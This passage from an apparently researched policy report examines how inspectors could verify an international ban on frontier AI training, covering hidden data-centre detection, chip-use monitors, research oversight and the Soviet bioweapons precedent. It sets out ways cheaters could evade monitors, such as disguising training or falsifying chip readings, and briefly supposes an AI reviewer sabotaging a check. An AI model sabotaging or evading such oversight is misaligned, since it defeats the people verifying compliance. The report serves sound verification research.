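These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Electricity monitoring probably scores higher from abroad than at home because a government searching at home has better tools. The rating for using supplier records from abroad looks too high for small clusters, since Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors might see only samples of the sales data.

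### Satellite and aerial images

A satellite photograph shows a building's size, the power lines leading to it and the equipment outside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubt that analysts can use images to tell an AI data centre from any other data centre. They think analysts may also struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, and suggest cooling equipment as the best clue.

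In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used American building statistics and manufacturers' designs to work out how that clue weakens as a site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Rows of tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones |
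| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same equipment |
| 100 | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 43% of commercial buildings have packaged units of this kind |

Ten thousand chips fit in about 2,000 square metres. A building that small with a row of cooling towers beside it would look odd in satellite images, but the same chips inside a large factory that already has cooling towers would add little that a satellite could see.

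The evidence for a detection limit near 10,000 chips is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their estimate also assumes that the building isn't disguised. If it is, they don't think investigators could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

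Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimetres across. They still show only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to them. Satellites can pass over a state without its permission, so foreign governments will depend on them more when a state is less cooperative.

Construction is often easier to spot than the finished site, because a big project takes many months of digging, deliveries and electrical work. If a government built the site before the agreement, fewer people would have been looking for those signs. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to start gathering this intelligence before an agreement takes effect.

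### Heat

An infrared camera measures the radiation that warm surfaces give off. Most buildings warm up and cool down over the day, but a data centre's temperature stays within a narrow range because its chips run around the clock. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for this pattern, so a series of day and night images is more informative than a single image. Scher and colleagues expect most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to have a distinctive heat signature.

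Image resolution limits what thermal satellites can detect. Each pixel in a thermal image from Landsat-8, a widely used American satellite, is about 100 metres across, so a 2,000-square-metre building is smaller than one pixel and blends into its surroundings. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, can make out features as small as 3.5 metres by day or night. Clouds also block infrared light, which leaves gaps in any series of images.

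The operators of a secret data centre can't avoid producing heat, but they can choose where to release it. They could build beside a steelworks, so that the warmth would be attributed to the steelworks, or build underground and use water to carry the heat away. Other industries that run all night look much like a data centre from above, so a warm roof is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that the building is a data centre.

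### Electricity use

An H100 draws 700 watts at full load, or roughly 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip when the rest of the server and the network are included. The middle column of the table is based on this range. The last column counts data centres above 10 MW and above 0.1 MW, using figures from a 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

| H100s | Power | Ordinary users of similar size |
|---|---|---|
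| 100,000 | 130–150 MW | Aluminium smelters, large bitcoin mines |
| 10,000 | 13–15 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, along with paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1.3–1.5 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.13–0.15 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of other commercial customers |

The figure for data centres above 10 MW is probably too low because the study missed many in China and many that companies run for their own use. Even so, investigators could visit every known site of that size, but not all those in the bottom row. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a project that used them would need less power than the table shows for the same number of H100-equivalents.

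A utility's records show when a customer uses electricity as well as how much. An office's demand falls at night and at weekends, while a data centre's stays high and nearly flat. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run continuously have the same pattern. Bitcoin mines are the hardest to distinguish from data centres, since they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. American officials have identified 137 Bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That is an average of 75 MW each, enough to power at least 50,000 H100s.

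Utility records are useful only if they are accurate, and a government that hides a data centre can also tell its utility what to report. Foreign analysts can instead look for the transmission lines and substations that a very large site needs, which show up even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues point out that burying a line takes a long time and the work would be visible to satellites. They also suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, in case one has secretly become a data centre. A site could avoid the grid by generating its own power, but it would then need a fuel supply, and its generators would add to the heat it gives off.

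The example project from earlier sections, which uses 1,600 chips to match GPT-4's training run in a year, would draw 2.1 to 2.4 MW. All these methods are weak at that size. A cheat could shrink the signal further by spreading the chips among small sites, but this would leave more traces of other kinds.

### Supplier records

Investigators can also try to find the building by tracing the chips. Chip manufacturers know their first customers, and server makers and distributors know the next ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 78 percent of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. It could place only 15 percent in particular buildings, though it searched only for the largest sites.

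The remaining 4.5 million chips include 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips with no known owner. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is loose because a million chips could be spread across ten sites of 100,000 each. A single site holding them all would need well over 1,000 MW and would be almost impossible to miss.

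The main advantage of sales records over satellites is that there is no obvious limit on the size of data centre they can help detect. But a buyer can lie to the seller, as the smuggling cases showed. Spot checks wouldn't help much with a few large frauds, because an inspector who examines a random 5 percent of the records has a 95 percent chance of missing any particular forged one.

Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that the suppliers' public statements or private documents could reveal a hidden site. One standard design for 8,192 chips needs 292 network switches. A buyer who has obtained chips from smugglers still needs switches, cooling plant and heavy electrical equipment, and may hide those orders less carefully. Baker and colleagues also recommend checking news reports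 and social media posts, which may accidentally expose a construction project.

### Inspection on suspicion

Inspectors can confirm suspicions raised by other methods. The racks, cables and cooling equipment make a large data centre unmistakable from inside, and Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for sites with as few as 100 chips. Even with 24 hours' notice, an owner hiding 10,000 chips would have to remove about 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be difficult to do unnoticed under drone or satellite surveillance.

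Inspectors need an address before they can visit a site. If 50 teams each visited two sites a week, they could inspect 1,325 data centres in about three months, but 30,000 would take nearly six years. Neither count includes factories or mines. To find sites with fewer than about 1,000 chips, inspectors therefore depend on supplier records or on people who know about the project.

A host can also refuse or delay a visit. A refusal is some evidence of concealment, but governments have other reasons to keep foreigners out of military bases, and another refusal from a state that always refuses reveals little. A treaty could make refusals more informative by setting out in advance how hosts may protect secrets that inspectors don't need to see. For instance, it could let the host cover equipment that is too small to hold a server rack.

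Declared sites need attention too, because an owner could hide an extra hall inside a registered data centre, where its power use and heat would not look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their design plans. The same check could reveal rooms that the owner left off the drawings.

### Could the chips go under the sea?

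Some analysts have worried that a state could hide a data centre on the seabed, where cameras can't see it and cold water removes the heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) studies this possibility in detail.

Underwater data centres exist, but they are small. Microsoft kept one on the seabed off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers drawing 240 kilowatts. It ended the programme in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander now runs commercial ones off Hainan. The usual design is a sealed steel pod with a cable to the shore for electricity and data.

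The study's scenario is a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They would draw 150 to 200 MW and occupy 75 to 100 pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Each pod would need to handle about 2 MW, more than any independently verified underwater system has handled. Teague and colleagues found no serious problem with power, since undersea cables already carry far more. Cooling would be easier than on land.

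Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a large data centre underwater. At the failure rate that Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, a training run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Many repairs are simple on land, such as unplugging a connector or wiping dust off an optical fibre, but nobody can reach into a sealed pod to do them. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's underwater capsule failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, partly because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen instead of air. But nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links, which are arguably the worst problem in large clusters. A state could install many spare links and chips and accept long delays, but it would do so only if secrecy mattered more than cost or speed.

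**Heat.** The study estimates how much the site would warm the sea above it:

temperature rise = heat released / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

The heat capacity here is for a cubic metre of water. If a site 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat and the warm water mixes through the top 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3°C. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. In nearly still water, the rise would be about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when warm water stays in a thin layer at the surface. A cheat would therefore have to avoid lakes and sheltered bays, where building in secret might otherwise seem easiest. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant produced around 5,900 MW and released the water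 at the surface.

**Sound.** Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the country's grid. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of the pods to detect the hum. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so placing the device would usually require the host's permission or a covert mission. The American navy's network for tracking submarines works best in deep water and would be little help near the shore.

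The sound would be harder to identify than to hear, because ships' generators, offshore platforms, pumping stations and wind farms all hum at the same frequencies. A single wind turbine is probably louder than the whole hidden cluster. To confirm the source, investigators would have to scan the seabed with sonar from a small underwater vehicle, which an alert host could easily notice. The study therefore recommends that the agreement allow such surveys, and a state that objected would draw attention to its coast.

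**Construction.** The site is probably easiest to detect before it starts work. About 60 ships can lay undersea cable, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues assume that a similar number of shipyards could make the pods. Satellites can monitor the yards, and cable ships carry transponders that broadcast their position. If a crew switches its transponder off, radar satellites can still detect the ship, even through cloud. A cable could escape notice if a state laid it before monitoring began or disguised it as part of a wind farm. But the site would still need repair ships, which would keep returning to a place with no declared installation.

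Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible but unlikely, because a state has easier places to hide a data centre. In a mine or an excavated cavern, technicians can reach the machines on foot, the operators can generate their own power, and the digging looks like mining or civil engineering. Intelligence agencies already have ways of sensing underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart propose using them to search for data centres. A hall disguised as an ordinary industrial building is simpler still, since the equipment comes by lorry and the staff arrive like any other workers. Both may be easier to find than a seabed site once they are running, but far fewer people would notice them being built.

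The underwater scenario is also much larger than a violator would need. At the same power per chip, 1,600 H100s would fit in two pods, with less than one failure a day across all of them. At that scale, the main reason not to put them under the sea is that a warehouse would be enough.

### How do weak signals combine?

Investigators will rarely have proof from a single source, so they have to decide how much several uncertain ones tell them together. Bayes' rule gives the method:

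new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if a site exists / chance of this result if none exists)

This example uses invented figures. Investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a hidden data centre. They check satellite images, electricity data and supplier records, which are independent of one another. If a site exists, each source has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. If none exists, each has a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm.

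The odds that a hidden site exists start at 1 to 9. Each source that finds no sign of one multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so the probability falls to 5.5 percent after one such source, 3 percent after two and 1.6 percent after three. Three sources can therefore make investigators fairly confident that there is no hidden site, even if each source misses half of all sites. The table shows the probabilities after other results.

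| Sources that raise an alarm | Probability of a hidden site |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| One | 24% |
| Two | 85% |
| All three | 99% |

Finding no sign of a data centre counts as evidence against one only if the source provided usable data. A satellite that passed over on cloudy days, or a utility that never sent its records, provides no evidence either way.

The example depends heavily on the three sources being independent, and a competent cheat would make sure that they weren't. A site deep in a mine with its own generators avoids both the cameras and the electricity records. Suppose that in 40 percent of cases, the cheat hides the site so well that all three sources are bound to miss it, and that in the remaining cases, each source independently misses it one time in six. Each source still misses half of all sites. But the chance that all three miss the same site rises from 12.5 percent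 to about 40 percent, so the second and third sources add almost nothing to the first. If all three find nothing, the probability that there is a hidden site is now 5 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

The best additional source is therefore one that fails for a different reason from the others. Infrared images add little to ordinary ones if the chips are underground. A record of missing network switches would be just as informative wherever the chips were, and so would information from people on the project.

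### What do false alarms cost?

False alarms become a bigger problem when investigators search every building in a country. Suppose they use three sources with the same invented error rates to screen 30,000 buildings, one of which hides a banned cluster.

| Rule for sending inspectors | Innocent buildings flagged | Chance of flagging the real site |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen source raises an alarm | 1,500 | 50% |
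| At least two of the three do | about 220 | 50% |
| All three do | about 4 | 12.5% |

Inspecting a site only when at least two of the three sources raise an alarm works much better than relying on one source. It finds the real site just as often, with a seventh as many visits. Waiting for all three alarms would miss the real site seven times out of eight.

These numbers also assume that the alarms are independent of one another. A cheat who suppresses several alarms at once breaks that assumption, and so does ordinary industry. A bitcoin mine, for example, has large cooling equipment, stays warm all night and draws a steady load, so it would set off several false alarms at once. Investigators can remove much of this problem by listing known mines, smelters and other heavy users of electricity and visiting them early. A cheat would then want to convert a site after the visit, so inspectors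 would have to return at random times.

Repeated visits to innocent sites also erode goodwill. A host country that has opened 200 factories for nothing may resist the next request, and its companies will complain about foreigners seeing their equipment. The harm would be worse if another government treated one strong alarm as proof and took action against what turned out to be a smelter. In the invented example, a single alarm still leaves a 76 percent chance that no hidden site exists. The remaining 24 percent chance is easily high enough to justify a closer look, but far too low to justify punishment.

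### How much time would investigators have?

Two recent attempts to model secret AI projects estimate how long such a project would need to reach its goal. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the group expects authorities to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to the essay, the group also estimates that a state using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors.

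The first figure is much higher than the 78 percent that Epoch AI has traced to owners, though governments could demand records that Epoch AI can't see. If 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips were missing, that would be about 300,000, which is within the range that Scher expects to escape. Those chips would draw around 400 MW, so their owner would almost certainly divide them among many sites. The decade is also the time needed to gain a decisive advantage, not to commit the first violation. At the speed that earlier sections assumed for undeclared chips, 300,000 H100s would pass the draft's Strict Threshold in less than three hours.

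*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause, one behind the other. It calculates how long the follower would take to catch up after a secret advance, and how much monitoring it would take to deter one. The required monitoring increases as the catch-up time gets shorter, until it costs more than the countries are willing to pay. In the paper's worked example, a 36-month pause leaves enough time for an unopposed breakout at every starting date shown.

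Neither text estimates how long it would take to find a hidden site, but a hypothetical detection rate shows why the length of the project matters so much. If investigators had a 20 percent chance of finding a given site each year, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding it within ten years. A state trying to reach superintelligence with a small share of the world's chips would probably be caught before it finished. A project using 1,600 chips in a warehouse would take only one year and have an 80 percent chance of finishing undetected.

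## Could inspectors tell what declared chips and known researchers are doing?

A government could break a ban without hiding a building, by training a forbidden model in a data centre that inspectors already visit or by putting well-known researchers to work on forbidden methods. MIRI's draft uses the term "chip-use verification" for checking that declared chips do only permitted work. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, while engineers develop devices that could take over part of the checking.

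### Limiting the links between chips

Training a large model needs much faster links between groups of chips than running one does. An owner could therefore reassure inspectors by installing links that are too slow for training.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design of this kind. It divides a data centre into "pods", such as racks of 72 chips, each just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. A device limits each pod's outside traffic to one gigabit a second, and a router sends every request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to pass work to one another. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chip-hours, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

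The equipment is ordinary, and inspectors wouldn't need to see model weights or customers' data. The main drawback for owners is less flexibility, because a pod is only allowed to answer requests. If a model needs to search the web or run code, a machine outside the pod has to do it, and researchers who want to adjust a model must work elsewhere.

Nobody has built the design or tried to break it, and Lucid Computing used an AI research tool to produce the estimates. A bigger problem for a ban is that the design only hinders the training of models too large for a single pod. At the speed the company assumes, one pod performs about 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, so it could reach the draft's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 40 days. Link limits could keep a declared data centre from training a model far beyond the frontier, but inspectors would need another method to detect smaller banned runs.

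### Recomputing a sample of the work

Inspectors could also check that a data centre's outputs really came from a permitted model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a procedure with four steps:

1. Devices on the data centre's cables turn all the traffic into short codes called hashes. Any change to the traffic would change its hash.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the owner keeps the traffic itself.
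3. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching traffic into a guarded set of computers with no outside connection.
4. Those computers run the declared model again on the same inputs and report only whether the outputs agree.

Random selection keeps the checking cheap. If a share f of the outputs is false and inspectors check n of them, then:

chance of finding at least one false output = 1 − (1 − f)^n

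If one output in a thousand is false, checking 5,000 outputs gives a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one false one. The working draft's target is to keep the cost of monitoring below 10 percent of the hardware's price, and ideally below 1 percent.

A match proves where one output came from, but not what the chips did the rest of the time. Inspectors would also have to add up the computation the declared work needed and compare it with what the chips could have done. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates this accounting as probably practical, although no one had demonstrated a robust version when the essay was written. The essay concludes that governments could securely remove the fast cables between racks with a year's notice. It leaves open whether the methods they could install in that time would slow training much, although the author later became more optimistic.

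A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because a software fault or a cosmic ray can also change an output. The working draft warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that excusing every fault would let a cheat pass off violations as faults. It therefore recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate and how much the owner must disclose at each stage.

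Engineers are working on parts of this system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record hashes of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre with 100,000 or more chips. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a mathematical check that a declared model produced an answer. The check takes milliseconds, while earlier methods took minutes, but it doesn't cover training, so it can't show what a data centre's other chips are doing.

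### Recognising training by its power use

Training, unlike inference, also causes brief dips in a chip's electricity use. They occur at each weight update, which draws less power than the other stages of training.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program that learned from these recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

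They then disguised training in four ways. The program caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises, even when it had not learned from that disguise. For the fourth, it caught between 48 and 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent once they added a rule aimed at the update. All four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat who escaped detection would still train more slowly.

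*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using a monitor trained only on permitted work that flags anything else. Inspectors therefore don't have to anticipate every disguise. On one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

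The result depends on a complete and accurate recording of the permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the owner's chips. When the recording left out part of that work, the monitor's alarm sounded almost constantly, so inspectors would know that something was wrong. But a corrupted recording could cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors could catch some of these failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm sounds.

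False alarms would be a problem at full scale. If each chip raised one every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips raising them at the same time, which a large training run would cause. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip, so nobody yet knows how the method would perform in a full data centre.

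An easier approach uses readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier from nine such readings, taken once a second. It doesn't measurably slow the chips and needs no access to code, weights or data. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, it detected 98 percent of disguised training on average, but only 43 percent of training that used the hardest disguise. Its main weakness is that the owner's software supplies the readings, so it would suit a regulator dealing with mostly honest companies better than it would suit two rival governments.

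None of these monitors would be enough alone, because the draft allows some training. An inspector who knows that a chip is training still has to find out how large the run is and whether anyone approved it.

### Counting operations inside the chip

A trustworthy counter inside each chip would let inspectors measure the size of a computation directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the counts.

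One stronger design would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1 percent of its area in total. Each would let the chip work only while it had operations left in its allowance. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. A ban that started soon would have to do without them for 5.5 to 8 years.

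*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects on-chip features to give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but warns that owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure. A rival government would also have to trust the firms that designed and made the new ones. Ansari thinks it would be enough for inspectors to be able to see that someone had tampered with a chip, as in nuclear inspections, and considers a perfectly tamper-proof chip the wrong goal.

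| Method | What a clean result shows | Cost to the owner | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link limits | The site can't efficiently train a model much larger than the permitted ones | Ordinary equipment, but chips can only answer requests | Parts on sale, full design only proposed |
| Recomputing samples | The declared model produced the recorded outputs | Target of 1 to 10 percent of hardware cost, plus guards | Early prototypes of parts |
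| Outside power probe | The chip's activity looks like permitted work | A probe on each chip and constant physical security | Prototypes on one H200 |
| The chip's own readings | The same, if the owner reports honestly | No measurable slowdown | Prototype on nine chip types |
| On-chip counter | How many operations the chip has performed | Under 1 percent of chip area, but only in new chips | Proposed, no working prototype |

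If a ban had started in late 2026, it would have had to rely on inspectors at the sites, slow links and whatever monitoring engineers could install quickly. These measures are stronger together than alone because they fail for different reasons. But MIRI acknowledges that indirect methods are hard to make robust against someone trying to defeat them. If governments still didn't trust the result, they could demand to see everything the chips do, according to *The Closing Window*. As a last resort, they could switch their chips off and let their rivals check that they were off, but they would lose the income from running existing models.

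### Why would chip controls miss so much research?

Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would miss a lot of research, because testing a new idea can take very little computing. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop. About half needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide, and about two-thirds needed less than that of 16. About two-thirds also took less than 10^22 FLOP in total. Researchers could therefore have developed most of these innovations on chips that the draft lets people keep undeclared, in runs that nobody has to report.

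The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation to test, many because they only sped up an existing calculation without changing its result.

Better methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek used slower chips, and its model performed at least as well. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but even a much smaller gap would support the point.

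Barnett counted only published successes, so his totals leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models and whatever companies keep secret. He also covered only pre-training. His totals therefore understate the compute that the research used. But most of the inventors had plenty of chips and little reason to economise, so they might have managed with less.

The hardware used for innovations has been doubling roughly every year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, and caps on chips would slow research more. But researchers who could no longer get large clusters would choose ideas they could test on smaller ones. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

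### Can new methods be caught when they scale up?

The draft's list of approved training methods covers runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would make it harder for researchers to apply small-scale discoveries to larger models. Inspectors could probably automate most of the checking of developers' code against the list. The list would start with the major methods already in public use, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

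A cheat might want to use declared chips despite this risk, because a small experiment often doesn't show whether an idea works. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites AI developers who say that many ideas do well in small tests and then fail in larger ones. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some of the most valuable methods bring most of their benefit in large runs. A team that can't run large tests would therefore have to rely on ideas that may not work.

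This check covers only monitored chips. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 undeclared H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, so their owner could run about 50 tests of that size in a year. A hidden site with 1,600 chips could run one such test in less than two hours. The approved list would therefore restrict a private researcher much more than it would a government with a secret data centre.

### How many researchers would inspectors have to watch?

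The number of people with relevant expertise depends on which skills matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues consider tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate, although counting every software engineer and everyone at an AI chip company would give tens of millions.

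Monitoring looks manageable at the lower figures. Fifty interviewers who each saw two people a day could speak to 5,000 researchers in ten weeks, while 70,000 would take them nearly three years. But the figure in the hundreds is based on opinion within the field, and nobody has tested how quickly others could replace the leading experts. Someone who isn't on any list might also come up with an entirely new approach to AI.

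A ban would deter many of these people even without monitoring, since most people and companies obey the law and investors would stop funding illegal research. Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If 10,000 people do such work today, that would leave the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 people. They might achieve little working alone with few chips, but a government could bring many of them together and give them a hidden cluster.

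### Which methods would reveal forbidden research?

Scher's catalogue, published in June 2026, contains 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research. Eight are for secret projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for declared chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Using an informal judgment of costs and benefits, he ranks whistleblowers first for secret projects and computer-assisted code review first for declared organisations.

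**Whistleblowers** need a safe way to report and a reason to do so. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A reward would do little for an informant who is imprisoned, so he also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 10 then has about a 10 percent chance of exposure that year, a team of 50 about 40 percent and a team of 500 over 99 percent. A state can lower these odds by choosing loyal people and threatening their families. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower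 programmes as ready to use but of uncertain effect.

Intelligence agencies can look for the same people from outside, through intercepted messages, payments for rented chips, unusual hiring or informants inside the project. Scher expects AI research to be harder to spot than past weapons programmes because its only conspicuous equipment is chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. But researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search of their offices and computers could find these records. He suggests an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches.

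**Interviews** are already part of arms control, since the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Inspectors could interview colleagues separately and check their accounts against each other and against company records. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room would discourage a frightened witness from talking. Lie detectors would help little. American intelligence agencies use them to screen staff, but scientists haven't established that they are reliable for this.

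**Embedded auditors** would work full-time inside companies that used to develop frontier models. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor would have a harder job, because a forbidden experiment can look much like ordinary work on a product. Auditors would need to understand why a team had changed a few lines of code, and few people who have never worked in the industry have that expertise.

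**Code review** by an AI system could cover far more material than human auditors can read. The system would screen programs, experiment logs and research documents, and report only signs of a violation. Scher thinks this would be difficult because foreign inspectors would have to confirm that the right review took place every time, and the system would have to be skilled, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the check. His catalogue also leaves open what research a ban should cover. This is a more basic obstacle, because neither people nor programs can apply a definition consistently until governments agree on one.

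These methods would work better against a company breaking the rules alone than against one with its government's help. Code review and auditors cover only declared sites. A government could avoid both by moving 50 researchers to a secret site, and other countries would then have to rely on informants, intelligence and signs that the researchers had left their old jobs.

### Would the price be too high?

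Some of these measures would intrude deeply on people's lives. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, review of papers before publication, and secure workplaces that ban phones. He warns that governments could misuse them to persecute opponents, suppress legitimate research or spy more widely. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

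American law already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret and lets the government block publication of some patents. These precedents are an imperfect guide to a ban on AI research, because computer scientists often share their work openly and the same skills are used in medicine, business and teaching. Such a ban would affect many more people than nuclear secrecy does.

Protecting small-scale work also conflicts with stopping banned research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly so that inspectors can leave smaller activities alone. But many of the innovations that Barnett studied needed only a handful of chips. A government could protect more freedom by monitoring only the main companies and a short list of experts, but some research would then continue elsewhere. This still seems better than watching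 tens of thousands of people, because much of that research would need larger tests to be useful.

Trade secrets are easier to protect when checks are automated. Hashes don't reveal the traffic behind them, and an automated reviewer can report a violation without showing anyone the code. A human auditor remembers what he saw and could pass a valuable training method to a hidden project. That is a good reason to automate routine checks and send people in only when a check finds something suspicious.

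All methods that rely on people would lose much of their value if AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher notes that such systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human experts, and a project that used them would have fewer people who could inform on it. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so inspectors could screen users' requests to models at declared sites. They could not do this at secret data centres, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge for any ban on research.

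## What do past secret weapons programmes show?

Governments have hidden weapons programmes from their treaty partners, and at least one religious sect hid one from the police. These cases show how long such programmes stayed secret and what exposed them. They help test estimates of how well inspectors could enforce a ban on AI development, but only where the programmes resemble AI development.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

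The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest precedent for a great power cheating on a ban. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons. Britain's first draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site verification. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme.

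About 60,000 people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme at its peak, including 9,000 scientists with relevant knowledge, according to reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. Many worked for Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian organisation. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 disease agents and the means to spread them, and at least seven plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year. But according to Leitenberg, the stockpiles still held ordinary strains instead of genetically modified ones, and the delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

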